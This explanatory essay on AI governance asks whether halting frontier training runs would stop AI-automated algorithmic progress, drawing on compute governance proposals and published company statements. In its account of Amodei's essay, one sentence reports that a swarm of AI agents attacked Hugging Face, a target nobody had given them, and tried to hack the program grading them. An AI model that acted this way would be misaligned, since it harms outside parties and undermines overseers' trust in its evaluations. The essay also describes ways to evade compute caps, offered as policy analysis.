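# Whether halting frontier AI training stops AI-driven algorithmic progress

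## What a training halt stops and what it leaves running

A training halt is a rule that forbids AI training runs above a set amount of computation. A government could impose one by law, or several could agree on one by treaty. Some advocates want a halt to begin once AI systems can do much of AI research. They worry that, after that point, each model will help build a stronger successor and capabilities will grow faster than people can learn to control them.

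A halt on frontier training would leave existing models available. Their owners could keep selling them, and could also set thousands of copies to work on better ways of training AI, for use in smaller runs immediately or in a very large one as soon as the halt ends. People who broadly agree about the danger disagree about how much this matters. Some think stopping the large runs would achieve most of what a halt is meant to, while others think it would achieve little unless research stops too. Much of the disagreement is about how AI companies use their computing power and which of those uses a halt would restrict.

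### Four uses of the same chips

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights after each batch to make its predictions slightly more accurate. Researchers score these predictions with the pretraining loss, where lower is better. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the loss measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

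Analysts measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and chip capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 processor. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 11,600 H100s running at full speed for 100 days. In practice it would take many more, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Post-training is further training of that finished base model. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. A rule that halts training can easily fail to cover post-training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that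 AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached such a limit could still release a noticeably more able model. A limit set in FLOP would also have to specify whether post-training counts towards the total.

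Inference means running a trained model without changing it, as when a chatbot replies or an AI agent writes software. The remaining large use of computing power is experiment compute, which researchers use to test an idea by training small models with and without it and comparing the results.

The same chips can do all four jobs. When a halt stops the largest training runs, the chips they would have used can run experiments instead, unless another rule prevents it.

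### Effective compute

AI developers can make a better model by spending more computation or by spending it better. Improvements in methods and data that give the same capability for less computation, or more capability for the same, go by the name of algorithmic progress. A common way to put the two together is

E = C × A

where C is the training computation in FLOP, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some starting date, and E is effective compute, which forecasters use as a stand-in for capability. If today's methods need a third of the computation that last year's needed to reach the same result, A has tripled.

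An example with invented round numbers shows why the argument centres on this formula. Suppose the largest run today uses 10²⁶ FLOP, A is 1, and companies left alone would multiply C by 4 and A by 3 each year. A halt freezes C at 10²⁶. The position two years later depends on what happens to research, as follows.

| After two years | C has grown | A has grown | E has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 16× | 9× | 144× |
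| Halt, algorithms improve as before | 1× | 9× | 9× |
| Halt, AI researchers speed this up to 10× a year | 1× | 100× | 100× |
| Halt, research slows to 1.5× a year | 1× | 2.25× | 2.25× |

The halt is the same in the last three rows, but it nearly stops progress in one and hardly matters in another. The rows differ in how fast A grows, which a limit on training runs affects only indirectly.

The level of the limit also matters. If it is set at today's frontier, developers can use every algorithmic gain immediately to train a stronger legal model. If it is set a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP, A must rise a hundredfold before a legal run can match today's frontier models. The wait is log(F/L) ÷ log(g) years, where F is the size of the frontier run, L is the limit and g is the yearly growth factor of A. With F/L = 100, the wait is about 4.2 years if A triples each year and two years if it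 grows tenfold each year.

The formula is crude because it treats A as a single number that holds at every scale. Some improvements (compute-dependent innovations) help only in very large runs, and a trick that works in a small test may not work in a run a thousand times larger. The formula doesn't naturally account for gains from post-training or from better software around the model. It also doesn't show where growth in A comes from, which is partly the ideas of people and AI agents and partly the chips used to test them.

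### The research loop, and where a halt cuts it

Research automation, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, is already well under way. The fullest public account from inside a company, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), covers most of a five-step loop.

1. Someone, or some model, picks a question and proposes an idea. For a model this is inference, and a training halt leaves it legal. Anthropic's researchers looked at 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point and had another model judge whose next step was better. The company's best model of November 2025 beat the person 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. That sample favours the models, because the researchers chose moments where the person had gone astray. On 127 other moments, where the person's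 move was already strong, the models' suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

2. The model writes the code. This too is inference, and legal. In May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

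3. The model runs the experiment and reads the results. Most experiments are far too small for a limit on frontier-size runs to touch. In one project, agents had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, in about a week, closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, on about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. That last caveat shows where a halt does bite on experiments, because it forbids any test that itself needs a frontier-size run.

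4. The developer puts the winning ideas into a full training run. Above the limit, this is the step that a halt forbids. A run below the limit with the improved methods stays legal, and so does post-training of an existing model if the rule ignores it or the extra FLOP stay within the allowance.

5. The better model takes over the next round. Using it is inference and therefore legal, but under a halt there is no new frontier model to use. What researchers have instead is the old model, perhaps with better post-training, and perhaps with faster inference software that lets the same chips run more copies of it.

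A FLOP cap prevents the fourth step at full scale but leaves the first three intact. The old model can repeat those three steps as often as the chips allow. Developers either use its findings in whatever training runs remain legal or accumulate them as an algorithmic overhang, a stock of improvements they can apply all at once when training resumes.

Anthropic's own account supports two different answers about how fast that reduced loop could run. The company reports that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, and that AI advances mostly by small steps of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are good at this, which suggests that research would continue quickly under a halt. But the company also says large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a team can run and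 how fast. That makes chips the constraint, so adding AI workers to a fixed stock of chips might achieve little. The worst case for a halt is a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster with no new chips. Anthropic's figures don't settle whether one is possible, because they measure how well models do the separate parts of research, mostly with people still choosing the direction.

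### Why the question is live

Until 2026 all this was mostly a matter for forecasters. Over about six months the companies themselves took it up.

In its June paper Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier AI so that alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) and social institutions could catch up. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and outsiders could verify it. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and the agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Anthropic thinks a company stopping alone would achieve much less and would mainly change who is in front. It also considers cheating a harder problem than in earlier arms control,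 because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the full text and counts 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which covers research as much as training. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they name no limit, trigger or method. A FLOP cap is only one measure that might meet their request. The statement probably had to be vague to attract so many signatories. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether slowing would ever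 be necessary, while Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed believing that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown.

In September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing part in building the next generation. His second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, such as METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. It then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally to coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He writes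 that "pacing does not mean halting model training".

The slowdown in Dario Amodei's follow-up essay at the end of November is nearly the opposite of a training halt. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), quotes its main commitment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A halt would instead forbid training the new model but still allow existing models to be used for that research. Anthropic has also tried a very small version of a halt. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh, in *AI* (2026), reports that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

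Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and an amended prospectus had stated that it might "imminently" reach this point. On 10 November, between the publication of those two essays, it announced in a second amendment that it had. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this judgement on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in its report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true, since one judgement is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

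A halt would remove any part of the expected doubling that depends on models Anthropic has yet to train, but would leave any part that depends on the rate of progress current models and staff already sustain. The published wording does not give the proportions.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the original October prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to rivals without it. If that reading is right, a company under a halt would have a strong commercial reason to use whatever research the rule still allowed.

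### Two things a halt might be for

People want a halt for two reasons, and the same halt can serve one and fail the other.

The first is to keep AI systems above some level of capability from existing at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism of the July statement Mowshowitz reprints, holds that society should deal with superhuman AI "by just not going there". This standard judges a halt by the strongest model that anyone can still build while it lasts. A limit at today's frontier starts to fail as soon as algorithms improve, while a much lower one fails later, depending on how fast A grows. A training halt also does nothing about the dangers of existing models. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities froze today, and reports that one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities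 within weeks.

The second aim is to buy time before such systems arrive. A halt that lets some progress continue can still be worthwhile if it delays dangerous models by more time than the overhang later makes up. In the table above, if companies kept buying chips through the two-year halt and algorithms improved as before, their first run afterwards could reach the full 144×, the same level as without a halt. Häggström calculates that if six generations of models separate the present from the point of no return, Amodei's 14-day wait buys 84 days, and only on the generous assumption that no progress happens and no overhang builds up in the meantime.

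Amodei and the forecaster Eli Lifland also disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are good enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland says he believes that getting the risk very low will take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks it will probably also take an international agreement. He wants to pause all AI research and development as soon as possible.

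How to judge the research that a halt leaves legal also depends on which of the two aims someone has. For someone who wants no stronger models at all, every improvement that the old models find undermines the halt. The judgment is harder for someone who wants to buy time, because the agents that look for better training methods can also work on safety, as they did in the experiment on weak supervisors. Banning their research could prevent much of the safety work that the halt was meant to allow time for.

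## The case that a training halt does most of the work

Some people who want a halt would leave research entirely or mostly legal. They expect existing models to keep producing ideas, but they think research would slow so much without bigger training runs and more chips that the world could live with the remaining progress. They also think governments can police chips far better than ideas.

### The researcher stops improving

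A software intelligence explosion requires the AI doing the research to get better at it with each round of improvement. Extra copies of one model can try more things, but they share the same blind spots. The gain in research judgement that Anthropic measured between November 2025 and April 2026 came from a change of model rather than extra copies, and a training halt would prevent the next such change.

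More copies may also help less than expected. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, assumes in its model that a hundredfold increase in coding labour only about doubles research effort, and that no amount of coding labour raises it more than fifteenfold.

There is some direct evidence that bigger training runs make better agents. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods across its family and varied the model size. The researchers compared the models on METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time, which they mostly estimated from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training computation in a roughly straight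 line over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider two families decisive.

Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade came from compute-dependent innovations, which help more in larger runs. Most of the innovations the group tested help equally at every size, and together these gave less than a tenfold gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* more cautiously suggests that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of compute-dependent innovations, but the estimates are very uncertain.

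DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. This weakens an apparent counterexample to the case for a halt, DeepSeek-V3. Its Chinese developer had limited access to the best chips and trained it in about 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1. But the finding helps the case for a halt less than it seems to if the limit is at today's frontier, because developers could still use every innovation that works at today's scale and would miss only those that need a larger one.

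### Research lives off new chips

The other half of the case is that research has been fast because the chips available for experiments have multiplied every year. Whitfill and colleagues put this into an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute (not the effective compute that E stood for earlier). λ measures how much extra experiments speed research up, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into a steady rate as well:

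growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

When experiment compute (E) stops growing, the growth rate of A falls towards zero. If β = 1, a value chosen here for convenience, A then gains the same absolute amount each year instead of multiplying. Suppose A was growing 3.5-fold a year before the freeze, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. It reaches 2.25 times its starting level after one year and about 13.5 times after ten, whereas steady growth would have given 3.5 times and about 276,000 times. The tenth year adds only about 10%.

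A chip shortage would probably push researchers a little towards cleverer algorithms, but it should still slow their progress. Researchers with plenty of chips already choose the mix of thinking and testing that gets results soonest, so with fewer chips they should learn more per chip but less per month. The companies behave as though chips are scarce. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reports that several frontier laboratories feared they had spent too little on computing power. This is weak evidence about research, because part of their worry was customer demand.

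Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thinks around half of algorithmic progress, "maybe a bit more", is "downstream of hardware scaling". He concludes that without scaling, AI would progress at about a quarter of its present speed. This follows if larger runs account for roughly half of all progress and algorithms for the other half, because ending the growth in chips would remove the first half and, on his estimate, half of the second.

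The invented figures from the earlier table give nearly the same answer. Training computation grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew twelvefold. If computation stops growing and algorithmic progress halves (on a logarithmic scale), effective compute grows about 1.7-fold a year, and two years of ordinary progress take nine years. A run of the AI Futures Project's model also gave a fourfold slowdown for a freeze at the start of 2027, but less than a twofold slowdown for a freeze in 2029.

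Habryka proposes Plan A*, a variant of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. In Plan A, countries keep building data centres but slow the search for better algorithms. Plan A* would instead let algorithmic progress continue and rely on heavy restrictions on the supply of chips to slow it substantially. Habryka thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

He doesn't show how he gets that range, but his other estimate allows a rough check. At a quarter of normal speed, each year of ordinary progress takes four years, a gain of three. A gain of 15 to 30 years therefore implies that the danger would otherwise have been 5 to 10 years off. If it is only two years off when the restrictions begin, the same slowdown gains six years. Plan A* could gain more if its restrictions reduce the number of chips instead of only stopping growth, and less if AI labour makes up for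 part of the shortage.

### Chips can be counted

The practical argument for acting on chips does not depend on any of these estimates. Chips are physical goods, whereas an algorithm can leave a laboratory in an email or in somebody's head. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists three consequences of chips being physical. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. Governments can give chips to some users and withhold them from others, and they can measure the chips and how people use them.

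Very few companies make advanced AI chips. The AI researcher David Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, traces the most advanced ones to a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, with lenses from the German company Zeiss. Samsung and Intel may be a few years behind, and China's SMIC is further back. Most of the chips end up in large data centres that need enormous amounts of power and cooling. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare.

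Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, have drawn up the most detailed design for using this leverage, which they call a Compute Pause Button. They considered making dangerous capabilities the trigger and decided against it, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Computation is something a regulator can measure, and a limit on it applies before the dangerous model exists. Their design has several layers:

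- A secure processor, sealed in with each AI chip, counts the arithmetic and attaches a receipt to every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers from which training began, gives the total FLOP behind a model. The hardware halts a run that is about to exceed its cap.
- Each chip has a licence for a fixed amount of computation. When it has used this up, the owner must ask a regulator for more, which works even for chips with no internet connection.
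- A registry follows chips from the factory to their owners, and cloud companies check who is renting large amounts of computing power.
- Export controls and production quotas limit how many chips reach the market in the first place.

The sealed processors need several years of research. A software update could add licences to existing chips within about a year, but a determined owner might forge the licences or tamper with the software. A developer could also split one forbidden run into many small legal ones, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that regulators would need to link the small runs to catch this. They also concede that any fixed limit goes out of date as algorithms improve, so they propose an expert panel to lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation.

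Krueger adds that if governments wait, chips will spread, the models that anyone can download will get stronger, and a dangerous system will get cheaper to build, until the only way to prevent one is to monitor everybody. Acting early on a few factories and data centres would avoid that. This argument is probably the most attractive part of the compute-first view for people who dislike the idea of policing research.

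### Capping runs, freezing the chip stock and shrinking it

Proposals to "limit compute" differ in ways that matter a lot for research. A training halt caps the size of any single run, a freeze stops the total number of chips from growing, and a cut removes existing chips.

Suppose a company has 100 units of chips, with 10 on its largest training run, 40 on experiments and 50 serving customers, and that its chip supply would otherwise triple each year. If it keeps the same share for customers and moves any idle training chips to experiments, these invented numbers give the following results.

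| Rule | Experiment compute at once | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 360 |
| Training halt only | 50 | 450 |
| Frozen chip stock only | 40 | 40 |
| Training halt and frozen stock | 50 | 50 |
| Training halt and stock cut by 90% | 5 | 5 |

A training halt on its own leaves more chips for research than there would be without any rule. In the equation above, algorithms would get a small extra boost and then improve as fast as before. The argument that research depends on new chips therefore supports freezing the chip stock, and Habryka's fourfold slowdown assumes such a freeze. The argument about the researcher still applies to a training halt alone, because no larger model arrives to take over the work.

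A freeze without a training halt would still allow larger training runs. The company could put all 100 units into one run, making it ten times larger than before. Under this or any of the other rules, it could also move chips from customers to researchers.

The Compute Pause Button combines a cap on runs with tools that could enforce a freeze. Its licences could restrict experiments if the regulator refused to renew them for that purpose. The US senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centres, which comes closer to a freeze, though owners could still put newer chips into existing buildings.

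Krueger wants to shrink the stock of chips. Governments would buy out the chip companies, pay people to hand in unaccounted-for chips, and check one another's compliance under an international agreement. He thinks consumers would give up little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. But a hidden cluster matters more when there are fewer legal chips. A covert project with 100,000 chips is minor beside many millions of legal ones, but it could lead the world if governments had destroyed most other chips.

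### What has to be true

The compute-first case rests on claims that researchers can test, and some already look shakier than others.

1. *A model's skill as a researcher depends mainly on the size of its pretraining run.* A developer could test this by keeping one base model fixed, applying each new round of post-training to it, and measuring how well it does research. If skill keeps climbing, the loop can produce a better researcher under a halt. Kaplan's point that reinforcement learning can make a model noticeably more able at the same pretraining loss counts against the claim.

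2. *Research needs chips more than it needs labour.* Whitfill and colleagues assume this outright, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. In an appendix they add labour, L, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

   growth rate of A = (λ/β) × [(1−α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of L]

If E and L have been growing equally fast, Habryka's "half" corresponds to α = ½. A freeze on chips then halves the rate of algorithmic progress, but only while labour grows as before. If AI agents double the growth rate of labour, progress returns to its old speed. Other formulas limit how much labour can speed up progress, but the limit may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a version in which unlimited AI researchers on today's chips speed up software progress about thirtyfold, more than enough to offset the slowdown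 from a halt.

The growth of time horizons gives another test. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, horizons can grow twice as fast only if computing power for research and training does too. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If they double much faster while computing power grows no faster than before, something else must be speeding up progress, and AI labour is the obvious candidate.

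3. *Most algorithmic gains appear only in runs larger than the limit allows.* The test is to train models with and without each innovation at several sizes and see where the benefit starts. The claim is much easier to satisfy with a limit far below the frontier than with one at it.

4. *Regulators lower the limit as fast as algorithms improve.* MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerns how fast the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls. The headline figure is one estimate and another is 16-fold; the author expects about 20-fold over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. If that rate held during a halt, a legal run at a hundredth of frontier size would match today's best models in about a year and a half. At the ends of the range it would take between ten months and more than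 six years.

5. *Nearly all AI chips stay where inspectors can count them, and the rest are not enough to matter.* Governments can compare the chips that factories ship with the chips that owners declare. They can also watch how large a model people manage to train on scattered machines. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run so far has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. The margin may not last, since Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that trained models across separate sites with a hundredth of the connection speed developers previously needed, and with comparable results.

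## The case that a halt fails if research goes on

Other advocates of a halt expect much less from a cap on training runs, because people and AI systems would keep finding ways to do more with the runs that stay legal. They make three arguments that depend on different facts, so any one could be wrong even if the others are right.

### Progress through the other input

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that covers research as well as training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent the building of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspect how owners use their AI chips, and ban research towards more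 capable general AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary here because AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so progress could continue through one if only the other were limited.

Scher and colleagues infer from past trends that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After about fifteen months at that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

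The same trend also makes inspection harder. To stay equally sure of what anyone could build in secret, inspectors would have to track clusters a third as large each year as the year before. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings, and on this trend that allowance would have to fall below a single chip within three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. They think the realistic choice is between restricting a fairly small number of researchers now and monitoring everybody's computers later.

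They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If the computation needed fell steadily, regulators would see the treaty weakening and could tighten it, but a jump might come with little warning. Scher and colleagues particularly fear a jump that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, presumably because developers could apply it to models they already have.

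The strength of this argument depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same pace during a halt. The threefold rate comes from years when compute for experiments kept growing, so it probably wouldn't continue if the chip stock were frozen. But a training halt alone doesn't freeze the chip stock. To argue that a cap on training runs would fail by itself, Scher and colleagues only have to assume that research continues as it has.

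The length of the halt also matters. Someone who wants two years to study existing models may be able to accept a ninefold gain. Scher and colleagues think solving alignment could take decades, and over decades even a much slower trend would defeat a fixed limit.

### A method that needs only a few chips

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks the dangerous step will not involve large training runs. He bases this on four claims in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

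1. *Language models are the wrong kind of algorithm.* They get most of their ability from imitating human text. Byrnes believes that no amount of scaling or post-training will turn them into superintelligence, though he allows that he could be wrong.
2. *A better algorithm exists, because the brain runs one.* The design is simple enough to fit in the human genome, and without modification it went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody yet knows how it works.
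3. *It needs very little computing power.* Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the computation that developers spent on language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his figure is around 2 × 10²².
4. *Once it works at all, the rest is quick.* He expects between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, to separate the first impressive version from superintelligence.

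If Byrnes is right, a training limit would be nearly irrelevant. A run of 2 × 10²² FLOP is one-fiftieth the size of the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow, and 16 H100s at full speed could finish it in about two weeks. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people or groups around the world to be able to do this once the method is known. Knowing where all the giant data centres are would help only slightly.

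Byrnes does not conclude that governments should restrict research instead. The work that worries him is people experimenting with toy models and publishing papers and code, and he calls regulating that "a hell of an ask". The United States once put export controls on an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and the controls were unconstitutional. Byrnes would rather spend the effort on working out how to make such an AI safe before anyone invents it. His argument therefore weighs against relying on chip controls, but it supports restricting research only for readers who think such restrictions are more enforceable than he does.

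The LessWrong commenter RHollerith thinks the main danger is that thousands of AI researchers are free to talk and work together. RHollerith considers it very unlikely that all AI research will go underground, but would be "overjoyed" if it did, because lone researchers or small cells who can't publish would be much less dangerous.

Critics have used Byrnes's argument against Plan A, which would require companies to publish all their AI research. *AI 2040*, which sets out the plan, describes a scenario of the kind they fear. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results on an AI that could learn on the job from fairly little data. Because all research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice, and a frantic debate begins about what to do. Critics think the debate comes too late, because everyone who might misuse the idea has already read it.

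In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan's modelling replied that big jumps that work with far less than frontier computing power have been rare. The defender added that people have been able to think about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The defender would worry more if there were some reason to expect much more effort to go into the search under Plan A than before.

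A reply under Byrnes's post disputes his third and fourth claims. The commenter thinks a crude, inefficient version would come first and would need a big cluster. On this view, more than a year before a gaming card was enough, somebody would use far more chips to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. Language models also have a fairly simple core, which the commenter thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, yet they took many years to develop.

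This seems the better of the two replies, and it implies that a training halt would have some effect. If the crude version of a method needs a run above the limit, nobody can legally build it, and developers lose the money and experience it would have brought them. The effect may not be permanent, though, because researchers could keep improving the method at small scale until a working version fits under the limit.

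Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to trying. One commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* estimated the computation of a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. That amount of computation is less than a third of the limit in the draft treaty. But the commenter thought that cheap computing and growing investment, taken alone, did not justify putting the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

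Byrnes guesses, loosely, that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years. A two-year halt would probably end before then, but the method might well arrive during a twenty-year halt. He has kept expecting a new method as language models have improved, and he described a qualitatively different next generation in a later conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. Nobody can currently show whether a method that needs few chips is within reach. Scher and colleagues don't need to show that it is, because one success anywhere would defeat their treaty. They concede that the treaty's chip controls would not stop such a method, and they would extend its research ban to other approaches if those began to look promising.

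### Where the researchers go

A limit also changes which ideas are worth researching. At present, companies gain most from ideas that improve their largest training runs. Under a halt, nobody could use an idea in a run above the limit, so companies would compete by getting more out of the same number of FLOP. Talented people would move towards efficiency and small models, and some might take up the unusual approaches that Byrnes worries about. Competing at the legal frontier would also become much cheaper, particularly with a low limit, so universities and small companies could join in.

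Byrnes sees the beginnings of this in how researchers talk. When campaigners attack language models, people trying to build a more powerful replacement can reply that they don't like language models either. Nearly everyone he can think of who does this work describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks most of them are sincere. A training halt would also give them a practical advantage, because it would stop their biggest competitors but not them.

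Forethought, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, suggests strongly favouring algorithms that only work at large scale, since a small covert project can't use them. A training halt with no other rule encourages the opposite, because it removes most of the immediate value of work on compute-dependent innovations and raises the value of work that a covert project could copy.

The usual reply is that methods that need little computing power are the least likely to scale. Companies have looked for ideas that still help in very large runs and passed over tricks that help only small models. Those neglected tricks would be the easiest to find under a halt, and they would add little to the algorithmic overhang. Another commenter on Byrnes's post offered some indirect support for this, pointing out that several rival designs, including RWKV and Mamba, have caught up with the transformer without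 clearly beating it. The commenter took this as a sign that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone answered that the bottleneck might belong to the whole approach, in which case a really different approach could avoid it.

The strength of this reply depends on the purpose of the halt. Methods that don't scale do little harm if the aim is to avoid a jump in capability when training resumes, but they are a problem if the aim is to prevent stronger models in the meantime. A method that works only below the limit still makes the strongest legal model stronger.

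The reply also depends on scarcity leading people to ideas that only suit small runs. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample, because its best ideas suit large runs even though it was short of chips. But it faced no cap on runs and still trained a large model, so it had strong reason to look for methods that scale.

A more basic doubt is whether companies neglect efficiency at all. Computing power costs so much that every large developer already has a strong reason to save it. A halt would speed up this research only if companies are passing over good ideas today, perhaps because a modest, dependable improvement is easier to justify than a long shot. That is plausible but hard to measure from outside. When people do the research, this is therefore the most speculative of the three arguments.

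### When copies of a model do the research

Research automation strengthens all three arguments, though not equally. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would restrict, and training more takes years. A company with a good enough model can instead run more copies of it, which requires only chips. If a halt begins once AI can do much of AI research, research labour will be cheaper than ever.

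AI labour may offset some of the slowdown from a halt until there are too few chips for experiments.

A shortage of chips matters much less in Byrnes's scenario. Experiments on toy models use few chips, so the scarce resource has probably been people with good ideas and the time to pursue them. The defender of Plan A asked for a reason to expect far more effort to go into the search. Millions of hours of AI labour would be one such reason.

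Byrnes himself doesn't expect language models to find the new method alone. In 2025 he classed them with search engines and programming libraries as useful tools. Anthropic's later results suggest he underestimated what agents can do, but they don't show that he is wrong about the new method. People still chose the problem for the agents, and the models seldom improved on a researcher's step that was already strong. Inventing a new kind of learning algorithm probably depends more on judgement about which problems and steps to pursue than on writing code quickly.

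Automation makes it much easier to redirect research effort. A researcher who has spent ten years on large models may be slow to change fields, and a manager may not want to pay for a long shot. Copies of a model can go through a neglected literature and test hundreds of unlikely ideas at small scale. Most of the ideas will be bad, and somebody still has to recognise the good ones, but it matters less if 99 in 100 fail.

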